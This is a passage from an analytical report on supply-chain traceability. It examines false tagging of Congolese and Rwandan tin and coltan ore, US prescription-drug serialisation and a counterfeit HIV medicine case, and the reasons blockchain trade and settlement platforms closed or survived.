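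These figures imply that about four-fifths of the ore at Nzibira, a trading town, came from outside the approved mines. Officials credited one approved mine, Chembeke, with 22.8 tonnes in three months. Global Witness estimated its output at about a third of a tonne and found the mine abandoned when it visited.

Traders and officials explained where the rest came from. One trader had declared 1.5 tonnes from the unapproved Lukoma mine as coming from Kachuba, an approved mine that "everybody knew" had been idle for a year. A militia occupied Lukoma at the time and charged traders about $5 per 50 kilograms of tin ore. Global Witness acknowledges that ore from an unapproved mine doesn't always finance an armed group, but a buyer reading the logbook could not tell which sacks did.

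The problem at Nzibira dated back to at least 2016, when a visiting consultant estimated that the approved mines produced at most 1.2 tonnes a month. Agents had tagged 41 tonnes in March alone. Global Witness says that Pact commissioned the consultant's study, but Pact and ITSCI deny this. In 2018, the UN experts reported that agents were recording ore from areas under militia and army control as coming from unproductive mines near Nzibira.

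ITSCI (2022) replied that Global Witness had compared ore from about 25 ITSCI mines with the output of only the seven that met its own definition of "green". If so, much of the extra ore may have come from mines that ITSCI monitored, which would weaken the claim that four-fifths was illegitimate. It would not explain why officials recorded 22.8 tonnes as coming from Chembeke itself, unless they were recording several mines under one name. In that case, the records were still wrong about the ore's origin. ITSCI also said that the Lubuhu figure was much higher than the one in its own records, which it did not give Global Witness. Publishing output for each mine would let outsiders visit and check, but ITSCI treats those figures as confidential.

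### Two neighbours at Rubaya

The evidence from Rubaya, one of the world's richest coltan areas, is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend only on estimates of output. The companies SMB and SAKIMA held neighbouring concessions there. SMB left ITSCI for a rival scheme, Better Mining, at the start of 2019. Between 2017 and 2020, recorded output on SMB's land fell from about 800 tonnes a year to 175, while SAKIMA's rose from just over 100 to about 660.

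Eyewitnesses told the UN experts that only 70 to 150 people worked at SAKIMA's Nyagisenyi mine in 2020, although its recorded output was almost 210 tonnes, or at least 1.4 tonnes per miner. At SMB's Gakombe mine, about 1,000 miners produced slightly less than 100 tonnes, or 0.1 tonnes each. Satellite images covering two years did not show the usual signs of digging at Nyagisenyi. Either its miners were at least 14 times as productive as their neighbours, or much of the ore came from somewhere else. Some miners told the UN experts that they had carried ore across from SMB's land.

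ITSCI's baselines should have limited this, but the one for the three SAKIMA mines in the table was high enough to leave room for ore from elsewhere. It was 31.3 tonnes a month, against a UN estimate of 2 to 3, and included 6.8 tonnes for Mululu, a mine that both the UN sources and local miners said was not operating.

ITSCI said it had no reason to doubt these baselines, and blamed SMB's decline partly on SMB's late payments to miners. Provincial officials cited two new mines on SAKIMA's land, but their own reports showed no output from either. ITSCI also told Global Witness that when it shares baselines, recorded production tends to rise towards what people take to be the maximum. ITSCI gave this as a reason for keeping the figures private, but the pattern also suggests that some people were recording production up to whatever limit they were given.

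### Who applies the tags

False tagging was easy partly because officials were often absent. IPIS, a Belgian research institute, found in 2019 that workers sealed sacks away from the mine at 42% of the mines it visited. The next year, it found that government agents came less than once a month to almost 40% of the ITSCI mines it surveyed. Traders commonly attached tags themselves, against ITSCI's rules.

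The officials also had reasons to cooperate with traders. In one area, agents earned between $30 and $100 a month, and some sold tags. Many believed that any ore they refused would be tagged in Rwanda, which would then collect the tax, so tagging everything could seem patriotic. Pact said it had dismissed staff in four cases of misconduct over five years, and denied that its agents generally knew of false tagging and allowed it.

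ITSCI does not deny that fraud happens, but it rejects accusations that the fraud is systemic and that its managers covered it up. It says it helps companies find and reduce risks, and does not certify ore as conflict-free. In 2021 it reported 1,325 incidents, of which 876 concerned tags, implausible output or other problems with the chain of custody. These reports show that ITSCI looks for fraud, but the number of incidents is a poor measure of how much ore is involved, because one incident can concern a few tags or a whole trading centre.

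Rwanda is harder to check because neither its government nor ITSCI publishes output for each mine. A former Pact manager who worked there from 2011 to 2014 estimated that only about 10% of the minerals Rwanda exported were mined in the country. ITSCI called this far-fetched, and Pact said the manager had exaggerated how often mines were empty. According to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*, Rwanda declared an annual output of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of the three ores, but the UN experts found in 2025 that its own statistics institute, independent geological studies and industry monitoring data contradicted this figure. A government spokesperson replied that Rwanda has a regulated mining sector and has invested in processing.

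### Rubaya under M23

On 30 April 2024, M23, a rebel group that Rwanda's army supports, captured the Rubaya mines, which supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. ITSCI suspended all tagging in the surrounding territory on 8 May, so any ITSCI tag on coltan dug there since then is false.

In a December 2024 report, UN experts estimated that about 120 tonnes of coltan a month left Rubaya for Rwanda (United Nations, 2024). Witnesses saw convoys of four or five vehicles leave twice a week. Each vehicle could carry up to five tonnes. Full vehicles would have carried roughly 170 to 220 tonnes a month, so the experts presumably allowed for partial loads. M23 charged $7 a kilogram, or $840,000 a month on 120 tonnes. In Rwanda, traders mixed the ore with local production. The experts called this the region's most significant contamination of mineral supply chains in a decade.

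ITSCI disputes the estimate because 120 tonnes a month would be 1,440 tonnes a year, far more than the growth in its tagged exports from Rwanda in 2024, which was about 300 tonnes. But M23 held the mines for only eight months of that year, so the total at the UN's rate would be about 960 tonnes. Some of this probably replaced ore that people were already smuggling, and some may have left Rwanda without ITSCI tags. The growth in tagged exports is therefore better evidence of how much additional ore ITSCI's tags covered than of how much crossed the border. The smuggling apparently continued. Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking* reports that the UN experts counted 195 tonnes of smuggled minerals entering Rwanda in the last week of March 2025.

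Global Witness's *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) concluded that at least five of Rwanda's seven largest coltan exporters had bought ore from Rubaya. Over a year, its investigators interviewed smugglers and analysed customs data, and one posed as a trader from Rubaya. Four traders said that the coltan they sold to ITSCI members received ITSCI tags. One explained that the exporter attaches the tags in Kigali, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". None of the five exporters answered Global Witness's latest questions, though two had earlier denied buying such ore.

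The smugglers have first-hand knowledge, but their accounts are anonymous and outsiders cannot check them. ITSCI (2026) also points out that the investigation did not link any specific shipment to conflict. One smuggler said that Rwandan officials bring him as many tags as he needs, while ITSCI says it issues tags every two weeks according to each mine's plausible output. These claims could both be true if the output estimates are high enough.

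### ITSCI's shrinking share

ITSCI tags covered almost all of Rwanda's official coltan exports in 2024. In 2025, ITSCI traced 2,038 tonnes of coltan from Rwanda, while other countries recorded importing 3,264 tonnes. ITSCI (2026) puts its share of official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten ores combined at about half.

Some companies now use Better Mining or their own tracing systems. ITSCI has suspended six exporters for failing to show that they were checking their supplies, but suspension has less effect when an exporter can switch to another system. One company that ITSCI suspended in November 2025 started working with Better Mining the same month. Better Mining denies tagging conflict ore.

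ITSCI says that in December 2023 it paused its effort to gain recognition from the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body whose programme audits smelters. It says RMI is now ending the recognition scheme altogether. In May 2026, a new non-profit, The ITSCI Organisation, took over the programme. Until then, ITSCI had been run by industry associations that also represented many of the ore's largest buyers, which Global Witness had long criticised.

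All eight smelters that Global Witness identified as the main processors of Rwandan coltan passed RMI's audits in 2024 and 2025. RMI defends the audits and says that long gaps between mining and delivery can explain some apparent failures. But an auditor usually cannot see how much ore other smelters bought from the same mine. If a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month and three smelters each buy 8 tonnes a month under its name, each purchase looks plausible alone, but the total of 24 tonnes exceeds the mine's capacity. A shared ledger would be an improvement because it could add up the purchases, provided that all the smelters used it and somebody knew the mine's true capacity.

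### Circulor's ledger

Circulor, a British company, had already built a ledger for this trade. It went live in autumn 2018 at three Rwandan mines and an ore-sorting plant, according to LF Decentralized Trust. The goal was to prove "beyond doubt" that every bag of Rwandan tantalum ore was produced under approved conditions, without child or slave labour, but the system operated on a much smaller scale. Crowdfund Insider's *Rwanda Says it Will Use Blockchain to Track “Conflict Metal” Tantalum* quotes the head of Rwanda's mining board as saying that "at least one exporter" was using it.

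Circulor's system checked tags in more ways than a logbook can. LF Decentralized Trust's *Conflict minerals and child labour* lists scanners, weighing scales, facial recognition and QR codes, all feeding a permissioned ledger built on Hyperledger Fabric. Each tag could be used only at its assigned mine, according to Reuters' *Wooing investors, Rwanda hosts first tantalum-tracking blockchain*. Oracle, which supplied the blockchain platform, describes rules that compared each entry with the expected time and place and the site's declared capacity.

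These checks address several of the frauds that Global Witness found. One smuggler received ITSCI tags in a Congolese border town. With Circulor's system, he would also have needed a scan of an authorised worker's face and a location reading from the right mine. A mine operator in Rwanda said that people sometimes sold tags years after receiving them. Software could prevent this by cancelling old tags. If someone added ore to a sealed sack on the road, the next scale should show the extra weight.

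None of this stops someone from bringing smuggled ore to an approved mine before it is tagged. An authorised worker can then stand in the right place, weigh the sack correctly and attach a genuine tag. Facial recognition identifies the worker who makes the entry, but not a child who dug the ore. Circulor also compared the weight of ore entering a refinery with the weight of the product, but smuggled ore already in the sacks would not cause a mismatch.

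The capacity check helps only if the declared capacity is realistic. The three SAKIMA mines at Rubaya recorded an average of 33.5 tonnes a month in 2020. A ledger that enforced ITSCI's baseline of 31.3 tonnes would have rejected about 2 tonnes a month and accepted the rest, which was at least 28 tonnes more than the UN sources thought the mines could produce. Replacing the logbook with a ledger would have protected the false figures from later changes.

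It is unclear whether anyone independent has tested Circulor's system in Rwanda. The most detailed descriptions explain what the software was designed to do, and they come from organisations that sell or promote it. In a useful test, investigators would bring ore from elsewhere to a participating mine, with the regulator's permission but without warning the staff, and try to get it tagged.

Testing the ore itself would avoid relying on the tag. Germany developed an "analytical fingerprint" that compares a sample's chemical composition with that of ore from known deposits. Global Witness reports that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use it, questioning its reliability. Tantalum grade is simpler to measure and can also raise suspicion about a sample's origin. Global Witness saw a laboratory result above 41% for one sample, much richer than typical Rwandan coltan.

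## Prescription medicines: serial numbers required by law

Medicine manufacturers, unlike coltan mine operators, know exactly how much they have produced. US law takes advantage of this by requiring them to put a different serial number on every pack of prescription medicine, which is called serialisation. Companies that trade the pack must pass the number on, so they cannot decline to take part, as many shippers did with TradeLens. But while the industry was preparing for these rules, criminals sold American pharmacies tens of thousands of bottles of HIV medicine with forged histories, some of which contained the wrong drug.

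### A number on every pack

Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each pack must carry a square barcode that contains a product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, a lot number and an expiry date. Thousands of packs can share a lot number, but only one should have a given combination of product code and serial number. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Pilot Project Program Final Program Report* (2023) includes the Act's main terms.

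Suppose a manufacturer sells bottle 4417 to a wholesaler, which sells it to a pharmacy. With each sale, the seller must send the buyer an electronic record listing the serial number of every pack in the shipment. Each company keeps its own records, and there is no central database. If someone later suspects that the bottle is fake, each company must promptly produce its record so that investigators can follow the sales back to the manufacturer. The US food traceability rule also has each company keep its own records, but it tracks lots rather than single packs.

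Companies have to check only some serial numbers with the manufacturer. The FDA describes two main cases: when a wholesaler wants to resell a pack that a customer has returned, and when a pharmacy suspects that a pack is illegitimate.

The electronic rules for single packs were due to start on 27 November 2023. The FDA gave companies an extra year to get their systems working, then granted further exemptions with end dates that varied by type of company. According to Healthcare Packaging, the aim was to stop failures in data exchange from disrupting the supply of medicines.

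| Type of company | End of exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesale distributors | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies and other dispensers | 27 November 2025 |
| Small dispensers | 27 November 2027 |

The first three dates come from FDA's *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond Stabilization Period*. Most distributors met theirs, according to RAPS's *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August*. Small dispensers already had an extension from November 2024 to November 2026, which Drug Topics (2026) still gave as the date in August. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* now allows them another year while the agency studies how the rules affect them. The exemption covers any company with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians.

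### The MediLedger pilot

In 2019, the FDA selected 20 pilot projects to explore how companies could meet the new rules. Several used a blockchain, including MediLedger, led by the technology company Chronicled. MediLedger's 23 participants included the drugmakers Pfizer, Novartis and Gilead, the wholesalers AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, and the pharmacy operators Walgreens and Walmart.

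MediLedger's report on the pilot describes a ledger that treated each pack much as Bitcoin treats a coin. Only a pack's manufacturer could add it to the ledger. To sell a pack, the seller proposed a transfer and the buyer accepted it. A program on the ledger then checked that the seller was the recorded owner and rejected any attempt to sell the same serial number twice.

Wholesalers did not want competitors to see what they sold and to whom. The seller therefore sent the shipping details to the buyer in a private message, and the ledger received only hashes and a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof lets other members' computers confirm that a transfer follows the rules without revealing anything else about it.

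Chronicled estimated that Americans use 4.5 billion packs of prescription medicine a year and that each changes hands about six times. That makes 27 billion transfers a year, or an average of 856 a second, and the participants wanted capacity for 2,000 a second at busy times. They concluded that the system could reach this speed, and estimated that the ledger's computers would cost the whole industry $5 million to $10 million a year. This is about 0.1 to 0.2 cents a pack, excluding the scanners, software and staff each company would need.

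The pilot was better evidence of technical feasibility than of protection against criminals, because the participants discussed suspect packs as hypothetical scenarios. In one, McKesson scans a pack that seems to have come from the manufacturer, and the system warns that another distributor, FFF, already holds the same serial number. The cause could be a counterfeit, a scanning error or a manufacturer's mistake. The ledger would mark the pack as suspect and alert the manufacturer and everyone recorded as holding that number, but people would have to find out the cause.

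### Ordinary messages won

The participants thought a shared system would need 80% to 90% of the industry to join. That meant persuading most of the industry's more than 1,300 manufacturers, 100 distributors and 67,000 pharmacies and other dispensing sites. They also expected several rival systems, and no standards yet existed for connecting them.

Matt Sample of AmerisourceBergen, who led the pilot, told Ledger Insights that blockchain "solves the problem", but that other software providers had commercial reasons not to take part. One of those providers, TraceLink, ran its own blockchain pilot and found that the industry was "extremely unlikely" to rely on any single technology or platform, according to Packaging World's *Program Helps Understanding of Technology's Effect on Life Science Supply Chain*. The FDA did not endorse any technology.

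Companies instead send each other standardised electronic messages, in a format many already used before the pilot. When a wholesaler needs to check a returned pack, its software sends the serial number through the Verification Router Service, a network that forwards the request to the manufacturer's system.

MediLedger did supply one working part of this arrangement, a shared directory that showed wholesalers where to send each question. They needed it because manufacturers used different software providers. MediLedger kept the directory on its blockchain from 2019. In June 2023, Chronicled sold this product to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), whose members regulate American pharmacies. NABP made it part of Pulse, which it describes as a "centralized digital platform".

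Regulators have since found Pulse useful. Chain Drug Review's *Pulse by NABP Product Verification Service Being Used by Regulators* describes a case in which an Arkansas inspector used it on a phone to confirm that a pharmacy's Ozempic was illegitimate. The pharmacy had already become suspicious and set the medicine aside. The state suspended the seller's licence. NABP says regulators have scanned thousands of packs, and in 2026 it was adding chain pharmacies to the platform.

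Chronicled kept the MediLedger network but switched its use to contracts and "chargebacks". A chargeback is a payment from a manufacturer to a wholesaler that has sold a medicine to a hospital at a lower price the manufacturer had agreed to. An undated MediLedger announcement that the hospital group Prisma Health had joined describes the network as a way to streamline financial transactions. The posts that Chronicled published from its June 2023 sale to June 2024 are also about contracts and pricing, but it is unclear how active the network is now. Contracts and chargebacks suit a ledger better than tracking bottles does, because an agreed price is itself a record, while a tracked bottle can be refilled with something else.

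### Tylenol in a Biktarvy bottle

In August 2020, a customer of White Cross Pharmacy in Brawley, California, opened a bottle of Gilead's HIV medicine Biktarvy and found the painkiller Tylenol. The pharmacy replaced the medicine and told Gilead, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland. The Hospitalist reported that Safe Chain repeatedly refused to name its own supplier or hand over the bottle's sales history.

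Gilead began suing sellers in 2021. In January 2022, the company said publicly that a network had sold pharmacies 85,247 counterfeit bottles over two years, worth more than $250 million, or about $2,900 each. In *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies* (2021), the Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeit medicines, counts 140 companies and people in 13 states among those Gilead accused.

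Many of these bottles contained genuine medicine. Becker's Hospital Review's *Gilead says $250M in counterfeit HIV drugs ended up with patients* notes that Gilead also used "counterfeit" for genuine medicine with forged papers or altered packaging. Dealers bought bottles back from patients, removed the patients' details and sold the bottles to wholesalers as new stock. In some cases they refilled the bottles with another drug and resealed them with a different material from Gilead's, according to the complaint quoted in POZ's *Gilead Alleges HIV Medication Counterfeiting Operation*. pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network* reported that Gilead had received only a limited number of reports of wrong contents. This may be partly because the fraud was hard to notice, since a patient who found the right tablets in a resold bottle had no reason to complain.

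Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* describes sealed bottles that contained painkillers, pebbles or the wrong HIV treatment. One patient took an antipsychotic from such a bottle and became unable to walk or speak. Patients who received harmless tablets still missed doses of a medicine that controls HIV.

The forged papers made the bottles saleable. When a pharmacy in Tyler, Texas, bought Biktarvy from another wholesaler, the sales history led back to AmerisourceBergen, an authorised distributor. Gilead said that history was fake. It looked plausible, and only someone who asked AmerisourceBergen could learn that the company had never made the first sale listed.

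### The court cases

Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (2022) reported that Safe Chain was among several defendants that denied knowingly selling counterfeits. In July 2023, a New York judge refused to unfreeze the assets of another wholesaler, Scripts Wholesale, finding that Gilead was likely to win, according to Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al*. Safe Chain settled in February 2024 and accepted a ban on buying certain Gilead products. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Safe Chain Settles Unsafe Med Case* reported that it also agreed to forfeit $2.7 million.

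Prosecutors charged Safe Chain's three owners later that year. Adam Brosius pleaded guilty in April 2025 and received eight years in prison. In October, a jury convicted the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd over a scheme to buy and resell more than $92 million of illegally obtained HIV drugs (U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*). After the brothers' sentencing on 13 March 2026, the broadcaster WBOC reported that the owners' prison terms totaled 38 years. The case is under appeal.

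The trial evidence suggests that Safe Chain's owners already knew what better records would have shown. The Miami Herald reported that on 14 August 2020, Charles Boyd texted his brother that a patient had found a different drug in a sealed bottle from Gentek, one of their suppliers. Court records show that Gentek sold the brothers more than $42 million of black-market HIV drugs. One of Gentek's owners is serving a 15-year sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice says the Boyds conspired with at least five such suppliers.

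### What a ledger would have stopped

A ledger like MediLedger's could have blocked the forged sales histories. Suppose a Miami pharmacy sells bottle 4417 to a patient, who sells it to a dealer. The ledger still shows the Miami pharmacy as the owner, so the dealer cannot record a transfer to a wholesaler, and the wholesaler cannot record one to a pharmacy in Texas. The dealer also cannot fake a purchase from AmerisourceBergen, because recording a transfer from AmerisourceBergen requires its private key.

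The Texas pharmacy would still have to refuse bottles that arrived without a valid transfer. A dishonest wholesaler could blame a missing data file, since files also go missing in honest shipments. MediLedger's participants proposed handling missing files by asking the manufacturer whether the number was valid and, if it was, creating the transfer automatically. Bottle 4417 would pass this test because Gilead issued its number. The program would also need to check the recorded owner, which was still the Miami pharmacy.

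A corrupt pharmacy could get round even that, because US law does not require pharmacies to record which numbered pack they give to a patient. The Miami pharmacy could buy the bottle back and transfer it as if it had never left the shelf. Since the pharmacy would still be the recorded owner, the transfer would comply with every rule.

The messages that companies now exchange offer some of the same protection, but only when someone investigates. The Texas pharmacy's software can confirm that the number on the bottle matches the one in the wholesaler's message, but the numbers will also match if the wholesaler wrote the message to fit the bottle. An investigator who asks each earlier seller for its record will find the gap in the records. A ledger or a central database could check for that gap at every sale.

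### Retiring the number

The European Union's Falsified Medicines Directive requires pharmacies to check a medicine when they dispense it. The pharmacist scans the pack, and the system marks its serial number as retired. The system alerts the pharmacist if the number has already been retired, does not exist, or belongs to a stolen or recalled pack. It uses shared databases rather than a blockchain.

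This check is well suited to detecting the buyback trade. The first pharmacy to dispense bottle 4417 retires the bottle's serial number, so a second pharmacy that tries to dispense it gets an alert, however convincing the bottle's sales history is.

Scanning at the pharmacy also catches copied numbers. If a counterfeiter prints one genuine number on 50 bottles and pharmacies scan them all, the first will pass and the other 49 will raise alerts. If the system checked only whether the manufacturer had issued the number, all 50 would pass. However, if the first bottle scanned is a fake, the patient receives it without warning, and the genuine bottle may raise an alert when another pharmacy scans it later.

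| What the dealer does | Ledger that checks ownership at each sale | Scan and retirement at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Resells a bottle bought from a patient | Blocks it, unless the recorded owner helps | Raises an alert |
| Prints one genuine number on 50 bottles | Allows at most one through at a time | Passes the first, raises alerts on 49 |
| Buys a new bottle, replaces the tablets and sells it on | Passes it | Passes it |

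Neither system can detect the last fraud, because the number, the owner and the bottle are all genuine. The dealer buys the bottle at full price, recovers the money by selling it refilled, and then sells the real tablets without papers. Only a physical check can reveal this. Drug Topics tells pharmacists to look for unusual adhesive residue or a smell of solvent, and Gilead's investigators could recognise seals made of the wrong material.

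Scanning every pack also produces false alerts, for example when a manufacturer fails to upload a batch of numbers or a pharmacist scans the same pack twice. If the United States scanned 4.5 billion packs a year and 1 scan in 1,000 raised a false alert, pharmacies would face 4.5 million false alerts a year, or more than 12,000 a day. Gilead's 85,247 bottles came to about 43,000 a year. Even if every one of them had raised an alert, there would have been more than 100 false alerts for each real one. If only 1 scan in 10,000 raised a false alert, there would still have been about 11 for each real one.

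At the higher rate, pharmacists would soon learn to expect a data error, and some would probably dispense the medicine anyway. Holding back every suspect pack would protect better against counterfeits but would leave some patients waiting for genuine HIV tablets they need to take every day.

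## Why some platforms closed and others continued

The systems for food, shipping, diamonds, ore and medicines differed in who entered the data and how they tied goods to records.

| Project | Who enters the data | What binds item to record | Who checks the goods | Who pays and who benefits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Food Trust | Farms, packing houses, retailers | Lot number on a label | Nobody routinely checks the recorded origin | Suppliers do much of the recording; retailers get faster recalls | IBM stopped selling it in 2025; current use unclear |
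| TradeLens | Carriers, terminals, exporters | Container and seal numbers | Inspectors open some containers | Maersk and IBM covered the losses; cargo owners got tracking | Closed in early 2023 |
| Tracr | De Beers, then cutting factories | The stone's own surface and inclusions | GIA, if an owner submits the stone | De Beers pays, and gains if origin helps sell its diamonds | Running |
| Everledger | Everledger, using laboratory reports | Measurements and engraved report number | Grading laboratories | Investors covered the losses; jewellers and insurers could identify stones | Ran out of money in 2023 |
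| ITSCI (logbooks, not a blockchain) | Government agents, often traders in practice | Numbered tag on a sack | Pact's monitors visit mines | Companies in the ore trade pay; smelters and electronics firms get evidence for auditors | Running, with a shrinking share |
| MediLedger (medicine tracking) | Drugmakers, then each seller and buyer | Serial number on the pack | Pharmacists, if a pack looks wrong | Drug companies would have shared the cost; pharmacies and patients would have gained | Pilot only; the network moved to contracts and pricing |

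The closures have two likely explanations. One is commercial: rivals would not join a competitor's platform, suppliers paid while buyers benefited, or a shared database or data standard met the same need more cheaply. The other is that, because of the data-entry problem, customers would not pay for a ledger that could not show whether its entries about goods were true.

### How well the commercial explanation fits

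TradeLens is the clearest commercial failure. Maersk's rivals eventually joined the platform, but terminals and freight forwarders got little in return for their data, and too few customers would pay. When Maersk announced the closure, it said it had "successfully developed a viable platform". Carriers now provide tracking through a common data standard instead.

Everledger could record polished stones without the miners' permission, so rivals could not block it, but it never earned enough to cover its costs. Competing wholesalers worked together in MediLedger's pilot, but the industry then chose electronic messages, which many companies already used. Food Trust's suppliers did much of the recording, while Walmart got the faster recalls. This probably slowed the network's growth, but it is not enough to establish why IBM stopped selling Food Trust.

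The systems still running are useful to some companies even when many others haven't joined. De Beers can use Tracr to sell its own diamonds even if no other miner joins. GSBN, the Hong Kong shipping network, can speed up the release of containers at a single port. TradeLens, which closed, was much less useful to a customer whose carrier or port hadn't joined.

### Banks had the same trouble

Trade-finance platforms are a useful comparison because much of what they record has no physical form. If a bank uses a platform to promise payment to an exporter, the signed entry can itself be the promise, so nobody has to check it against physical goods. Ledger Insights' *Blockchain trade finance network Contour to shutter* counts four major blockchain networks for trade finance in 2019. Three of them had announced their closure or become insolvent by the end of 2023.

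About a dozen European banks launched we.trade in 2017 for sales in which the buyer pays after receiving the goods. It signed up 16 banks in 15 countries, according to Wragg's *Trade’s blockchain proponents face reality check as hype fades*. But Futurum Research's *HSBC, IBM, and SocGen Backed Company we.trade is Now we.broke* reports that only two of the founding banks fully deployed it. In 2020 it lost over $8 million on revenue of $4 million and cut about half its staff. It raised €5.5 million in 2021. In a memo of 26 May 2022, it said it had been "forced to discontinue" its business after its owners failed to reach an agreement (Trade Finance Global, 2022).

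Marco Polo served the same kind of trade and signed up more than 30 banks. It missed two launch dates, and after it went live in late 2020 its members used the new instruments for only a handful of transactions, according to GTR's *Marco Polo brings in liquidators as funds run dry* (2023). David Sutter, its chief product officer, told Wragg in 2022 that the failure of bank-owned consortia was "a business model problem more than anything". Marco Polo was then negotiating a $12 million deal with Bank of America, but the bank pulled out in January 2023, after several other blockchain projects had collapsed. Marco Polo filed for insolvency owing €5.2 million. Earlier failures helped cause this one, so the three closures are not independent evidence.

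Contour handled letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay exporters. In tests, it cut average processing time from ten days to under 24 hours. Its chief executive, Carl Wegner, said customers were willing to type in the data because they could draft the letter together with their bank and trading partner (GTR's *Contour to shut down as bank shareholders pull funding*). Still, a source told Ledger Insights in 2023 that Contour processed only 60 to 70 transactions a month, or about three for each of its 22 member banks.

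One founding bank took more than two years to start using Contour. Banks also still carried out the actual transactions over SWIFT, their existing messaging network, according to DigFin's *Digitizing trade finance in the post-Contour world* (2024). Bank staff therefore had to run both systems. Wegner pitched the company to 170 investment firms and family offices, but none invested. Xalts, a Hong Kong technology company, bought Contour in January 2024 to keep it running.

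Komgo, the fourth network, survived but replaced its blockchain with simpler technology. Its head of communications told Wragg that members of a private network would settle any dispute under the contract they signed when they joined. MonetaGo, which checks whether another lender has already financed an invoice, also dropped its blockchain after four years of live use and moved to ordinary cloud computing. Its chief executive said that blockchain suited low volumes and participants who wanted to run their own computers.

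Komgo and MonetaGo provide the best evidence that a conventional system could do the job more cheaply, because each stayed in the same business but replaced its blockchain with conventional technology. Both companies were judging their own decisions, but they had little reason to disparage a technology they had promoted for years.

### Australia's cancelled share ledger

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) had even less contact with physical goods. Its CHESS system settles share trades and records who owns which shares, and a share, like a bitcoin, can exist entirely as an entry in a register. ASX began work on a ledger-based replacement for CHESS in 2016–17 and planned to launch it in April 2023, according to *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) by ASIC, Australia's financial regulator.

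In 2022, ASX hired the consultancy Accenture to review the project. Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) found that sending each transaction to the ledger and back added delay. Transactions that changed the same data also conflicted with each other. If 1,000 trades all change one broker's holding of one share, for example, the system may have to process them one after another, however many computers it has. ASX and its supplier, Digital Asset, grouped transactions to avoid this, but the groups could hit size limits.

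Accenture also questioned why the system needed a consensus step, in which several computers agree on the record, when ASX was the market's central operator. Some of the trouble was ordinary mismanagement. ASX and Digital Asset had different views of how far the work had progressed, and their requirements sometimes conflicted.

ASX paused the project in November 2022 and wrote off A$245 million to A$255 million (ASX, 2022). Trading firms had spent an estimated A$100 million more preparing their own systems, according to Finextra. ARN reported that ASX gave up its plan to put a distributed ledger at the core of the system. The first part of a new replacement went live on 20 April 2026. Later that year, a court fined ASX A$20.5 million for telling the market in February 2022 that the old project was "progressing well".

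ASX already ran the market's settlement system, so it did not need to recruit rivals. Its project failed because it was badly managed and its design was more complicated than a central operator needed.

The bank and ASX projects failed even though their records were largely or wholly digital, which is evidence against the data-entry problem as a general explanation for closures. The problem may still have harmed platforms for physical goods. Testing this would require comparing the survival of physical and digital projects of similar size, age and funding.

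### Did doubtful data lower the price?

The two explanations can overlap. A customer who doubts a platform's data will pay less for it, and the platform's owner will then report a lack of revenue. Suppose an importer buys 100 consignments a year, and ten are falsely labelled, at a loss of $5,000 each. A platform that only records what sellers declare might deter one of the ten frauds, saving the importer $5,000 a year. One that also sends inspectors might prevent eight, saving $40,000. If each platform charged $20,000 a year, the importer would buy only the one with inspectors. The other platform's owner would know only that the customer found the price too high.

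Maersk and IBM were unlikely to announce that customers distrusted their records, so their statements are weak evidence on this point. Javier Gallardo, who ran the Port of Barcelona's competing data system, had no such reason to be tactful, and he too talked about price. Reporting on Everledger also focuses on money, in its case an investment that did not arrive.

Zuccaro studied 72 consumers and ten small food companies in Portugal and compared them with Italian firms. The consumers trusted the technology and said they would pay more for certified products, while the Italian firms used blockchain less after subsidies ended. People often say they would pay for things they don't buy, so the decline in use is probably more informative. But if the consumers meant what they said, doubts about data entry were not keeping them from buying.

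The ore trade doesn't fit the data-entry explanation well. ITSCI has the best-documented false records of any system in the table, and it is still running. A smelter that mainly needs paperwork for an auditor can use a false tag as easily as a true one, until somebody exposes it. Where customers are buying compliance, bad data may not lower the price. ITSCI has lost part of its market, which might reflect distrust, but some exporters left after it suspended them for inadequate checks.

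A platform could test whether unverified data lowers demand by offering the same tracking service with independent inspections to some customers, chosen at random, and without them to others. If many more customers bought the inspected version at a price that covered the inspections, unverified data had been lowering demand. The platform could also ask former customers why they left. If banks lent on the same terms whether or not a cargo was on the platform, they probably placed little value on its records.

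### What larger samples show

In *An Analysis of Blockchain Adoption in Supply Chains Between 2010 and 2020*, Vadgama and Tasca (2020) collected public information on 271 projects. They classed 23.2% as in production, 45.4% as pilots, 21.8% as in development and 9.6% as failed. These figures probably overstate the technology's success. A start-up with a finished product and no users could count as in production, and Vadgama and Tasca suspected that some companies kept discontinued pilots on their websites for marketing. The data also stop in June 2020, before TradeLens and the bank networks closed.

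Projects on Hyperledger, the software family that includes Fabric, did better than those on Ethereum, a public blockchain. About 36% of Hyperledger projects reached production and 1.7% (one of 58) failed, compared with 21% and 14.5% of Ethereum projects. Vadgama and Tasca suggest that large companies, which chose Hyperledger more often, can press their trading partners to join. Walmart's lettuce programme fits this explanation, but in the whole sample only 17% of public companies' projects reached production, compared with 29% of start-ups' and 10% of consortia's.

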